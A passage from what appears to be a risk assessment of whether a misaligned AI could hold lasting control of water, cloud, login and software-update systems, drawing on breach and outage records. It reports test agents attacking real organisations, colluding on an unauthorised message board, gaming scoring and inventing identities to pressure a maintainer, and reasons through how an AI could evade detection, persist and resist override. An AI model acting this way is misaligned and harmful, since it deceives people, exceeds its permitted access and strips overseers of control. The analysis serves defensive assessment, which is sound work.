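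In a campaign that ran from 2025 into 2026, an intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations. Claude identified a system at a water utility serving the Monterrey area as a possible route to the pumps and valves. The intruder got into office systems but failed to get further, and the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had compromised the utility's operational systems, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. A human directed this campaign, so it is only indirect evidence of what an AI agent would do alone.

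### Agents that attacked real organisations during tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents taking cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations. These incidents are the best evidence about how quickly people notice and stop agents that nobody is directing.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. It then moved to contain them. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the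 attack. METR thought that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The victim therefore knew about the attack at least four days before the only organisation that could switch off the agents learned that they were its own. The time taken to notice an AI intruder should be counted until whoever can stop the AI also knows. The dates also don't show that the intruder was fully removed, because an attack that ended on 13 July could have left a foothold that containing the agents would not remove.

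The three breaches by Anthropic's models took longer to come to light. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, while Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used internally. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Irregular, the firm that later tested Astra, had accidentally given the models internet access, and that Anthropic discovered the breaches when it reviewed its evaluations. The earliest breach may therefore have gone unrecognised for about three months. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Ending the test would not have cleaned those systems, because the package could keep running without the model.

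AISI's own incident was the quickest to end. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. On 28 July its security team spotted unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident within roughly an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos mistook a real open-source project for part of the test. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept malicious code, and it continued after concluding that the consequences were real. Obsolete describes the AISI cases as the first reported in which AI systems set out on their own to deceive real people. An agent could use such deception to gain legitimate access, which owners can't remove by repairing a flaw.

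AISI's agents operated for up to three days before anybody noticed and for about an hour afterwards. Only that hour counts under the definition of lasting control, and it was short because the agents ran on systems that AISI could shut down. Testers would not have that option if an AI ran on somebody else's machines. The agents also had little reason to stay. Investigators found that they had been trying to complete a test, and an agent with that goal has no use for access to a hospital's network a month later. A misaligned AI with a longer-term goal might behave very differently.

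### Agents in the hands of criminals and spies

On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a language model carry out stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but it gave no count and named no victims. MeriTalk quotes CISA's judgement that these programs let attackers work faster and against more organisations, without changing their techniques or the weaknesses they target.

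On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, one of the programs CISA listed. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that some intruders using it went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. In one case they compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 organisations downstream. Backup services are a worrying target because owners depend on their backups for a clean rebuild. The security company CrowdStrike said that one Chinese group had used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

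Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) describes the current programs as trading stealth for speed, which makes them likely to touch decoys and set off alarms with bursts of activity. But the article also quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, as saying, "The decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour." An agent that needs 16 minutes will have finished by then, even if it set off alarms. Agents may not always be so noisy, though, since Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that they can already explore networks and study large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts.

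### Whether an agent could copy itself

To survive the loss of its first machine, an AI needs copies elsewhere, which requires its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a machine to run them on and some way to pay for the computing. People can download the weights of an open model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it had tested by mid-2026, performed about as well at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't withdraw the model or monitor what copies do.

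A misaligned AI could cover its running costs with stolen access to AI models. Amazon's decoy computers recorded an operation in October and November in which agents stole the keys that customers use to buy this access. The agents then used the stolen keys to pay for the computing they needed to steal more. People set this operation up, and it didn't involve a model copying its own weights, but it shows that an agent can run at the expense of people who don't want it to run. Providers can end this access by cancelling the keys, if they know which ones have been stolen.

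The agent in the computer-worm experiment described earlier copied itself, though only on an isolated network. It is therefore reasonable to assume that today's agents could run copies of open models on poorly monitored machines. It is a much bigger assumption that one of the strongest closed models could take its own weights from its developer, find enough suitable hardware and keep running there unnoticed, because its copies would need far more computing power and its developer would have strong reason to look for them.

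### Holding a position after discovery

Once the owners start closing accounts, disconnecting machines and restoring clean copies, the intruder has to anticipate these steps and act faster than they do. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders to take these steps, and in AISI's own incident, the people who found the agents could also switch them off. *CyberPersistBench* is a closer test of this ability because it checks whether a foothold outlives the agent's access, but surviving a lost login is easier than surviving a team that keeps searching for months.

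The models' speed would help them in a fight, and so would their numbers, as the 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack suggest. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas points out that an AI doesn't tire or lose patience. But the flat evasion scores and the noisiness of current attack programs suggest that alerted defenders would often find today's agents. A sensible working assumption is that today's agents win the first few hours against most organisations, then lose to a prepared team that has an override they haven't captured, though an unprepared team might never beat them.

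This assumption will need regular revision. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### State-level agents

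Human intruders are the model for this level. In a joint advisory on Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese security firm, US and allied agencies described intruders who kept hidden footholds in network-edge equipment, which victims seldom watch closely. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* quotes a CISA official who said that actors linked to Beijing embed themselves in critical infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing". The BRICKSTORM intrusions described earlier show what intruders can achieve by being this patient.

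Skill on this scale doesn't guarantee success, because much also depends on the defenders. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports on two critical infrastructure organisations that asked CISA to test their security by simulating an attack. At one, the testers gained wide privileges and moved on to further systems without the security team raising an alarm. The other organisation caught and isolated the first attempt. The testers then had to start again from access they were given, and the security team still intercepted part of what they did. Two organisations that volunteered for testing can't represent a whole sector.

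An AI with the same skills as a state team would have the advantage of scale, since it could run hundreds of copies at once and attend to every victim around the clock. But it could find it harder to recover from failure. A government's hackers can lose all their access and try again next year, protected by a state that won't hand them over, while an AI that loses its last machine can't try again unless it has copies elsewhere or people who will restart it.

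### Superhuman agents

There is no evidence to report for this level, and some experts doubt that AI will ever reach it. An assessor should assume that such an agent can find a flaw in any software it can reach, can hide from every existing monitoring tool and has anticipated the owners' recovery plan. It would still need electricity and hardware. It couldn't send a command through an unplugged cable or alter a backup kept disconnected in a vault since before it gained access.

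The AI might still persuade somebody to plug the cable back in, so a physical override against a superhuman agent is only as reliable as the information its operator receives. In July, Claude Mythos was already inventing people to put pressure on a stranger.

The assumptions for each level, applied to the five tests, are judgements based on this evidence:

| Test | Today's agents | State-level agents | Superhuman agents |
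| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Days if somebody is watching, months if not | Several months, sometimes more than a year | Perhaps only when the agent reveals itself |
| Override | Works if it avoids the captured point, but may come too late to prevent damage | Works if the intruder hasn't spent those months capturing it too | Works only if it is physical and its holder has independent information |
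| Rebuild | Recent disconnected backups are probably clean | Backups from the whole period of access are suspect | Anything connected since the agent gained access is suspect |
| Substitution | Available unless it shares the same weakness | The intruder may already be inside the likeliest substitute | Only substitutes that work without networked computers are safe |
| Spread | Fast, wide and fairly easy to see | Slower, hidden and able to survive ordinary clean-ups | Fast, wide and hidden |

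The level of ability we assume can change whether the same target would give an AI lasting leverage. Suppose a water company keeps its last three monthly backups in a locked room. If an AI agent with today's abilities gets into its systems and is noticed within a week, the company can rebuild from at least two clean backups. If an agent with state-level abilities has been inside for 122 days, the median for espionage in Mandiant's cases, all three backups were made after it arrived. The company then has to rebuild from the original suppliers' software, which takes longer and gives the intruder more time to get back in.

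## Assessing cloud control planes and login systems

A company that rents computers from a cloud provider manages them by sending requests to the provider's control plane. The rented machines, which might run a shop's website or store a hospital's scans, belong to the data plane. Either plane can fail without the other. During a long Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage in Virginia in October 2025, machines that customers had already started kept running normally, but requests to start new ones failed for hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

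An intruder who takes over the control plane can start thousands of machines, copy or delete the data in every account it can reach, and create new accounts for itself, whereas capturing one rented machine gives it control of only that machine's work.

### How logins and signing keys decide who is in command

When an administrator logs in, an identity service checks the password and any second proof of identity, then issues a token, a temporary digital pass signed with the service's signing key. The control plane checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the signing key can make tokens in other people's names, and changing passwords doesn't stop them. The owners have to make every service reject the stolen key.

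A provider usually runs one identity service for its customers, so a single fault can lock many of them out. In September 2020, a faulty update to Microsoft's login service stopped people around the world from signing in. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that people already signed in were less likely to have trouble, as one would expect if their login tokens were still valid. Microsoft's engineers detected the problem within five minutes, but the automatic rollback failed and they needed about two and a half hours to correct the settings by hand.

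Companies other than the cloud provider can also hold privileged access. Many businesses let a supplier's app into their cloud accounts, and the supplier holds one credential that works for all of them. In a 2026 case covered by The Hacker News, the security firm Huntress confirmed that somebody had used one supplier's stolen credential to sign in to the accounts of 173 organisations. The credential would have worked at every organisation that had approved the app, even if the organisation had made no mistake beyond trusting the supplier.

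### How long providers take to recover from accidents

Because providers publish detailed reports on their accidental outages, these outages are the best available measure of how fast a cloud can recover when nobody is trying to stop it.

The AWS outage began when two copies of an automated program updated the same address record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One copy was running late and wrote an old version over a newer one. The other then deleted the old version as out of date, which left the record empty, and the automation couldn't repair it. Engineers found the source in 50 minutes and restored the record in 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage's total length.

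Knock-on failures accounted for the rest of the outage. The system that keeps track of AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them, tried to re-register them all, and was overwhelmed by the resulting queue. AWS had no established procedure for this recovery, so its engineers tried several fixes before selectively restarting parts of the system. A backlog of network settings then held up new machines for another five hours.

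On 20 October 2026, an underground cable fault cut power to a Google data centre in London. The backup generators did not start because their controller was still reading live voltage from a second supply line, which staff had disconnected for repairs. The batteries ran out within minutes. Google Cloud (2026) reports that power returned to the data halls in about 80 minutes, but engineers then delayed restarting services while storage devices recovered from the sudden loss of power, because restarting too early could have made the damage worse.

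The Microsoft 365 outage of 12–13 November 2026 lasted longest. The fault lay in the gateway servers that carry traffic to email and other services, so it wasn't strictly a control-plane failure. A change Microsoft made in July contained a defect that had no visible effect for over three months. Then Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, shifted its traffic onto the gateway that also served email, nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service, and North American demand reached its daily peak. Servers began to freeze, and their traffic moved to the remaining servers and froze those too. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* notes that a separate mechanism meant to contain such a failure also failed.

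| Outage | Reach | Time to restore | What slowed the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | Most services in the Northern Virginia region, and some sign-ins elsewhere | 14 hours 32 minutes; about 28 hours for some data-analysis systems | Overloaded queues and a stage with no recovery procedure |
| Google Cloud, 20 October 2026 | One of three London zones, with failures spreading into the other two | 6 hours 8 minutes for most customers | Damaged storage, and too little spare capacity nearby |
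| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026 | Email users in at least 74 countries | 23 hours 50 minutes, with final clearance the next morning | A wrong first diagnosis, and servers that failed again on return |

Microsoft's engineers spent the first three hours treating the problem as a surge in traffic. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* says each server then had to be removed from service, restarted, corrected, restarted again and returned to the pool. Servers that came back too soon froze again under the waiting traffic. The usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one that was months old, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Responders also had trouble keeping track. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) reports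 that they exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats.

Other large outages in 2026 were of similar length. Microsoft lost the network links to a Californian cloud region for five hours in July, and Financial Express lists AWS and Microsoft incidents in May that each lasted about 22 hours. A reasonable baseline for the length of an accidental outage is therefore 5 to 24 hours.

That baseline is too optimistic for an intrusion. Microsoft could return the same servers to use after correcting them because nobody had tampered with them. After an intrusion, engineers would have to check or rebuild each one before trusting it. Fixing the vulnerability everywhere could also take much longer than a day. Mint's *What is 'Code Red' declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* describes an internal memo, seen by Reuters, from Jason Henderson, who runs Microsoft's core 365 services.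 He wrote that in a separate recent incident an urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's systems worldwide. His target for the most urgent security problems was one hour from detection to safe deployment, which he admitted Microsoft had not yet met.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows what that fix was, or how much of the delay was deliberate. Providers release changes in stages because a faulty update that reaches every machine at once can do more harm than the original problem. But an intruder wouldn't have to wait for a staged release. GPT-6.2 Astra usually got through AISI's hardest simulated network in under a day, so five days would give such an agent a lot of time to find another way in.

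### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In 2023 a group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a body of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents, called the result "the espionage equivalent of gold", because the mailboxes included those of senior officials who managed relations with China. The group got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Accused of Cascade of Errors in 2013 Chinese Outlook Attack* (2024).

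The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The team saw unusual access to the department's mailboxes in mid-June, a month after the campaign began by Microsoft's later estimate, and reported it on 16 June. It could see this access because the department paid for detailed activity records. Customers on cheaper plans lacked those records and had little chance of detecting a similar intrusion. Microsoft has since moved some of the premium logging features into its standard plan, according to Practical 365's *Penetration of Corporate User Account Led to Data Loss and Exploitation*.

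Evicting the intruders meant making every service reject one key. By Microsoft's own account, it blocked the forged passes from business email on 27 June and finished replacing the key on 29 June, 11 and 13 days after the State Department's report. Microsoft spent most of that time discovering that the passes were forgeries and had not come from stolen devices, and the remedy then took days.

The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it in March 2021. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused a major outage. Replacing keys is the main remedy for a stolen one, but a provider that fears such outages will hesitate to do it. The Stack describes a later incident in which an accidental automatic key replacement stopped Microsoft's management gateway for US government customers from checking permissions.

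Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft announced in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked through a crash record, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. In March 2024 it admitted that it had never found a crash record containing the key, according to TechSpot's *Government review criticizes Microsoft for security lapses in "preventable" Exchange hack*. Microsoft closed the access it knew about, but because it did not know how the group had obtained the key, it could not be certain that the group had no other way in.

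### Midnight Blizzard and the secrets in stolen email

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It got into Microsoft's corporate systems in late November 2023 and read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft's security team discovered the intrusion six or seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024. The company told investors that it had removed the group's access to those mailboxes by about the next day.

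The intrusion continued after that. In March, Microsoft disclosed that the group had been using passwords and other secrets from the stolen email to get into, or try to get into, more systems, including source code repositories. Customers had emailed some of these secrets to Microsoft. In April, the US government ordered federal agencies to search their exposed correspondence and replace any credentials they found. Microsoft reported no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

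Microsoft knew about the intruder, acted within a day, and was still fighting it eight weeks later. A stolen password works like a foothold, but searching the victim's machines can't find it because it leaves nothing there. Microsoft had to work out what the intruder had read and change every secret in it, and customers had to do some of that work. This case is the closest in this section to lasting control, but the group kept the ability to regain access to parts of Microsoft's internal network and never showed that it could control the cloud.

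As far as investigators found, neither group stopped services, deleted data or changed what customers' machines were doing, so the dwell times of four to seven weeks are for spies who only read data. The provider would probably notice an intruder sooner if they used the control plane to start machines, which would run up bills and use capacity, or to delete data, which would bring complaints within minutes. An intruder who changed a few permissions and waited might stay hidden as long as the spies did.

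### The provider's possession of the machines

A cloud provider owns or leases the buildings that house its machines, so its staff can walk in and disconnect them, and nobody can use a stolen key to prevent this. The London outage included a small example of physical override. Staff first tried to switch the building's power supply remotely, but the controller blocked the switch because of its false voltage reading. People on site could tell without the controller that the building had no power. Staff then moved the building to a standby supply line designed for manual switching, and power began to return 54 minutes after the batteries had failed.

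Providers also have less drastic options. After its outage, AWS switched off the faulty address automation worldwide. Microsoft's July outage in California happened because automated systems removed too many network routes during maintenance. Cooter (2026) notes in *Microsoft's Californian outage* that services running entirely inside the region carried on as normal. Microsoft could presumably also isolate a region on purpose. This would stop an intruder from commanding machines there from outside, but a misaligned AI already inside the region would keep running until somebody stopped its machines.

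The most promising override is to freeze the control plane, so that it accepts no new commands while customers' machines keep working. AWS froze part of its control plane by accident, and existing machines stayed healthy. A freeze would stop the intruder from creating or deleting resources and from granting access, without shutting down the hospitals and banks that depend on the cloud.

A freeze might be bearable for a day or two but very damaging after a week. During the AWS outage, services that needed to replace worn-out machines or add more ran short, call centres dropped calls, and some customers couldn't reach AWS's support system. A freeze also wouldn't undo changes the intruder had already made inside customers' accounts, and such changes are the main way for an intruder to spread from a control plane. Suppose the intruder leaves one foothold with each of 1,000 customers, and each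 customer independently has a 99% chance of removing it. About ten customers would still have an intruder, and the chance that all 1,000 succeed is only about 0.004%. The remaining footholds would be a serious problem for those ten customers, but they wouldn't give the AI control of the provider unless one of the ten had privileged access to the provider's systems.

To use these overrides against an intruder, staff would need tools, doors and logins that work without the captured system, which a later section examines. They would also need reliable information about that system. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that Microsoft plans to have AI agents help its engineers analyse system health during future incidents. That could save hours when the fault is a bug. But if the intruder is an AI that can influence those agents, or is one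 of them, the engineers would need another way to see what their servers are doing.

### The customers' inability to leave

Customers can't leave a cloud quickly enough in an emergency. In London, Google had two other zones nearby, and many customers had set up automatic switching to them. Some of these switches failed because so many customers moved at once that the neighbouring zones ran out of capacity. Others failed because parts of the regional control plane still depended on the zone that had lost power. Customers of the bank Revolut couldn't pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*.

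A second region from the same provider helps when a building loses power, but it offers much less protection against an intruder who has taken over the control plane that manages both regions. A second provider is safer, though Scott Dawson of the payments firm DECTA, quoted in ITPro, asks how many banks know whether their backup supplier runs on the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

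Moving to another cloud provider takes far longer. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers the right to switch. It allows up to two months' notice and then normally 30 days for the move, which the old provider can extend to seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. These legal limits are for an orderly move with the old provider cooperating, and they suggest that substitution would take months.

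People can do without some services for a while, though it can be disruptive and expensive. When Microsoft 365 went down, people managed without email for a day. British health staff used paper records, police forces asked the public to telephone, and some Japanese companies went back to fax machines. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* reports that hospitals also cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. It cites an estimate of $7 billion in losses from the consultancy Anderson Economic Group.

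The cost of an outage may also delay the override. A provider that suspects an intruder in its control plane may have to choose between a hidden danger and a certain outage costing billions, and it may hold off while it looks for proof. A misaligned AI could gain time from this delay without threatening anyone. The assessor should find out how much evidence the provider would want before ordering a freeze.

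The provider's physical possession of its machines seems to outweigh customers' dependence on them, which can delay a disconnection but can't prevent it. A provider would probably regain control from today's agents within hours or days of understanding what had happened. For a state-level agent, the two espionage cases suggest weeks of hidden access and then a contest of two weeks to two months, with more time needed to clean up customers' accounts. This estimate could be too low, since the spies in those cases avoided attention and an AI with nothing to lose might fight harder. A superhuman agent could have corrupted the provider's software, backups and monitoring before anyone noticed. The provider could still cut the power, but it would then face a kind of clean rebuild that none of these incidents required, and no published figure shows how long that would take.

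### Deleted data and backups

Deletion can cause harm that continues after a misaligned AI has lost all control of a system. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google later explained that its staff had left a setting blank when they created the service, which gave it a one-year term. When the term ended, the system deleted it without warning UniSuper. Members couldn't see their accounts online for about a week, and UniSuper needed several more days to restore all its services.

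UniSuper kept copies in two locations, which should have protected it against the loss of either. In a joint statement with UniSuper, Google's cloud chief said the deletion had removed both. Google later reported in its review that the damage was limited to one region and that backups in its own storage service had survived. Both accounts agree that backups outside the deleted system made recovery possible, and the joint statement credited copies UniSuper held with another provider. If an intruder had deleted those backups too, UniSuper might have lost records it could not recreate.

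Drone strikes caused such a loss in March 2026 when they damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites. An outage tracker cited by Financial Express still listed both regions as unresolved in November, and recorded that some data stored only there could not be restored. The harm has lasted for months even though the attackers never controlled AWS's systems.

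Under the definitions used here, deleting data is a recoverable disruption if customers have good backups. Without them the harm is permanent, but the intruder gains no lasting control and loses whatever bargaining power the data provided. An assessor should record backups held outside the provider's control plane as a separate finding, because they do little to shorten an intruder's hold on the control plane but determine whether customers can recover when it ends.

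### What UK and EU regulators can require

Most governments have no direct authority over how a cloud provider designs its control plane. The UK and the EU have gained some through financial regulation, because banks rely on the same few suppliers.

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Rules in force since January 2025 require a designated supplier to map the resources behind its services to financial firms, test itself against severe but plausible disruptions, rehearse its response and report major incidents. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can demand information, commission an independent expert review, direct the supplier to act, and restrict or forbid its services to financial firms. The regime already covers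 Google Cloud, and ITPro reports that two of these regulators asked the company for more information after the London outage.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and in November 2025 the European supervisors named 19 critical suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead supervisor can inspect their premises and records and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the supervisor can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. As a last resort, national authorities can require banks to suspend or end their use of a supplier. The Act also requires banks to have exit plans for services that support their critical functions.

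An order to stop using a cloud is a poor remedy during an intrusion, for the same reason that customers can't leave on their own. Powers to inspect and require tests are more useful, because regulators can use them beforehand. A regulator could ask a provider to rehearse freezing part of its control plane, replacing its most powerful signing keys and rebuilding a region from protected copies, and to record how many hours each step takes. Both regimes already provide for testing, but they cover only suppliers to the financial sector, so a hospital benefits only if it uses the same cloud as a bank.

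## Assessing software update channels

A software update starts as source code, the text that programmers write. A build system, usually a group of servers, turns that text into a finished program. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the finished file and combines it with its signing key to make a signature. Each customer's machine downloads the file, computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key, which came with the original program. If the signature is valid, the machine installs the update, often with full administrative rights and without asking anyone. One publisher can therefore change millions of machines overnight, and so can an intruder who alters the program before the publisher signs it.

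An update's signature proves only that somebody with the key signed that exact file. It doesn't show that the file is harmless or that it was built from the source code the publisher meant to use. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that the best-known altered updates, sent out by SolarWinds in 2020, carried the company's own valid signature. A signature alone also doesn't show that a file is current. Shostack + Friends Blog points out that somebody could save the announcement of version 3.1 and resend it after version 3.2 comes out, so publishers also need to date and number their announcements.

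Most programs also contain packages, ready-made components that programmers take from public libraries. Two of the largest libraries are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Build systems often fetch new versions automatically, so an altered package can enter hundreds of companies' products without any of them changing their own code.

### What intruders kept after the false updates stopped

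SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. In an attack that the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, intruders hid a backdoor in Orion updates that the company signed between March and May 2020. Krebs on Security reported that fewer than 18,000 of about 33,000 Orion customers may have installed an altered version. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100 of them.

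The intruders spied unnoticed for almost nine months, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. In December 2020 the US government ordered its agencies to disconnect Orion, and Microsoft took over an internet address that the intruders used to command infected machines. This probably ended the intrusion for most customers, but the intruders had already moved deeper into the networks they cared about, and removing them from those networks took far longer. House Oversight Democrats (2022) quote a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US federal auditor, which says that in June 2021 CISA was still helping agencies that had evidence of further intruder activity. In January 2022 GAO still couldn't rule out "undiscovered persistent access". Six agencies had kept too few records to work out what had happened on their networks.

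Nobody can give an end date for the SolarWinds intrusion, because GAO could prove neither that the intruders had left nor that they were still there. The intruders secretly read correspondence and files, but they never showed that they could make an agency do anything.

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 caused damage but gave those behind it no lasting control. The attackers, who Western governments say worked for Russian military intelligence, had been able to alter updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, since at least April. They used the last altered update to scramble computers across Ukraine, and the damage spread to multinational companies. The US government later put the cost at about $10 billion. The malware displayed a ransom demand, but its design left the attackers no way to restore victims' data, so they had nothing to bargain with. The attack also ended hidden access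 that had lasted at least ten weeks, because the scrambled computers could no longer run the attackers' commands. Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers a week later. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 office computers in ten days, helped by one copy of its login directory that survived because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline.

An accident shows how quickly owners can repair machines when nobody resists. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't run long enough to download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were back online after six days and about 99% after ten. Those percentages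 include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still out of action after ten days was higher than 1%.

Somebody using the name Jia Tan gained legitimate authority to publish new versions of xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, after helping to maintain it for more than two years. Two versions published in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he announced the backdoor on 29 March, five weeks after the first altered version. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test editions of Linux. Distributors went back to older versions within days, and Jia Tan lost the right to publish. Nobody has reported that the backdoor was used.

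Jia Tan lost authority over the project when the scheme was discovered, but the discovery was luck. The scheme also took years of patient, friendly work under a false name, which would be much easier for an AI than for a person. Claude Mythos attempted a hurried version of the same thing during AISI's tests, when it invented people to press a maintainer.

### Packages that spread themselves

The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm in September 2025. It stole the publishing credentials of developers who installed an infected package, then used them to infect the packages those developers maintained. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages. The worm came back in November and December with the ability to wipe data, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*. Its source code became public in May 2026, so catching its original makers would no longer end the threat.

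A variant called ChainDrop struck on 4 August 2026. BTW Media reports 444 infected packages, 2,212 infected versions and a burst of malicious releases that lasted less than four hours. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the affected packages normally have more than two billion installations a month in total. That figure measures the packages' popularity. Nobody knows how many people installed an infected version or how much the attackers used what they stole.

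Deleting the infected packages did not finish the clean-up. Microsoft found that ChainDrop could also change the settings of coding tools so that it would restart when a developer next opened a project. In some circumstances it also left a component that would destroy data if the owner cancelled a stolen credential, which is what the owner most needs to do. This is a small form of leverage over the people doing the repair, and owners can reduce it by isolating the machine and saving its data before they cancel anything.

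ChainDrop infected the most packages of the large 2026 cases, but an earlier case was probably more serious because the intruders seem to have kept access despite an attempt to remove them. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP stole credentials from Trivy, a free program that checks software for security flaws. Trivy's maintainers replaced the credentials, but the group may have had access to the new ones, according to iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm*. Trivy was soon compromised again. LiteLLM, a popular program that connects other software to AI models, automatically installed the altered Trivy, which let the group publish two false versions of LiteLLM.

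Those versions were available for only 40 minutes, but the security firm CloudSEK estimates that they exposed the credentials of about 2,500 organisations (SC Media, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). CloudSEK reconstructed the number from stolen data, and nobody has confirmed it independently. The estimate came out in August, and paddo (2026) notes in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* that for five months nobody could say who had been hit. During that time, organisations that didn't know their passwords had been stolen had no reason to change them.

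### How soon owners notice and what they can shut off

Publishers and outside researchers now catch many false updates within two hours. In October 2026, researchers detected an altered npm package from the cloud company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after it appeared, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026) describes an altered tool from the French cloud company OVHcloud that stayed available for 94 minutes that month, until a customer reported it.

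Intruders who are harder to notice keep control of an update channel for longer. Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026) describes intruders who altered a backup program's update servers for five to ten minutes at a time between April and July 2026, then restored the original files. Researchers warned the publisher, AOMEI, on 7 June, and it first said the files had been tampered with on the way to customers. The researchers caught another false update on 16 July, and AOMEI replied that its initial review had found no breach. Google's investigators recorded one more on 20 July. The intruders kept control of the channel for at least six weeks after the first warning, mainly because AOMEI didn't believe the warning.

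Once publishers accept that something is wrong, they have strong control over the update channel. They can withdraw a version in minutes, a package library can block it, and operating system makers can tell machines to reject a stolen signing key. But these steps don't disable copies that are already installed. After SolarWinds, Microsoft could interfere with the intruders' commands by taking over their internet address. CanisterWorm, which followed the Trivy compromise, infected nearly 50 npm packages. It looked for its instructions on a blockchain, a public record kept by many computers, so defenders had no single server to seize.

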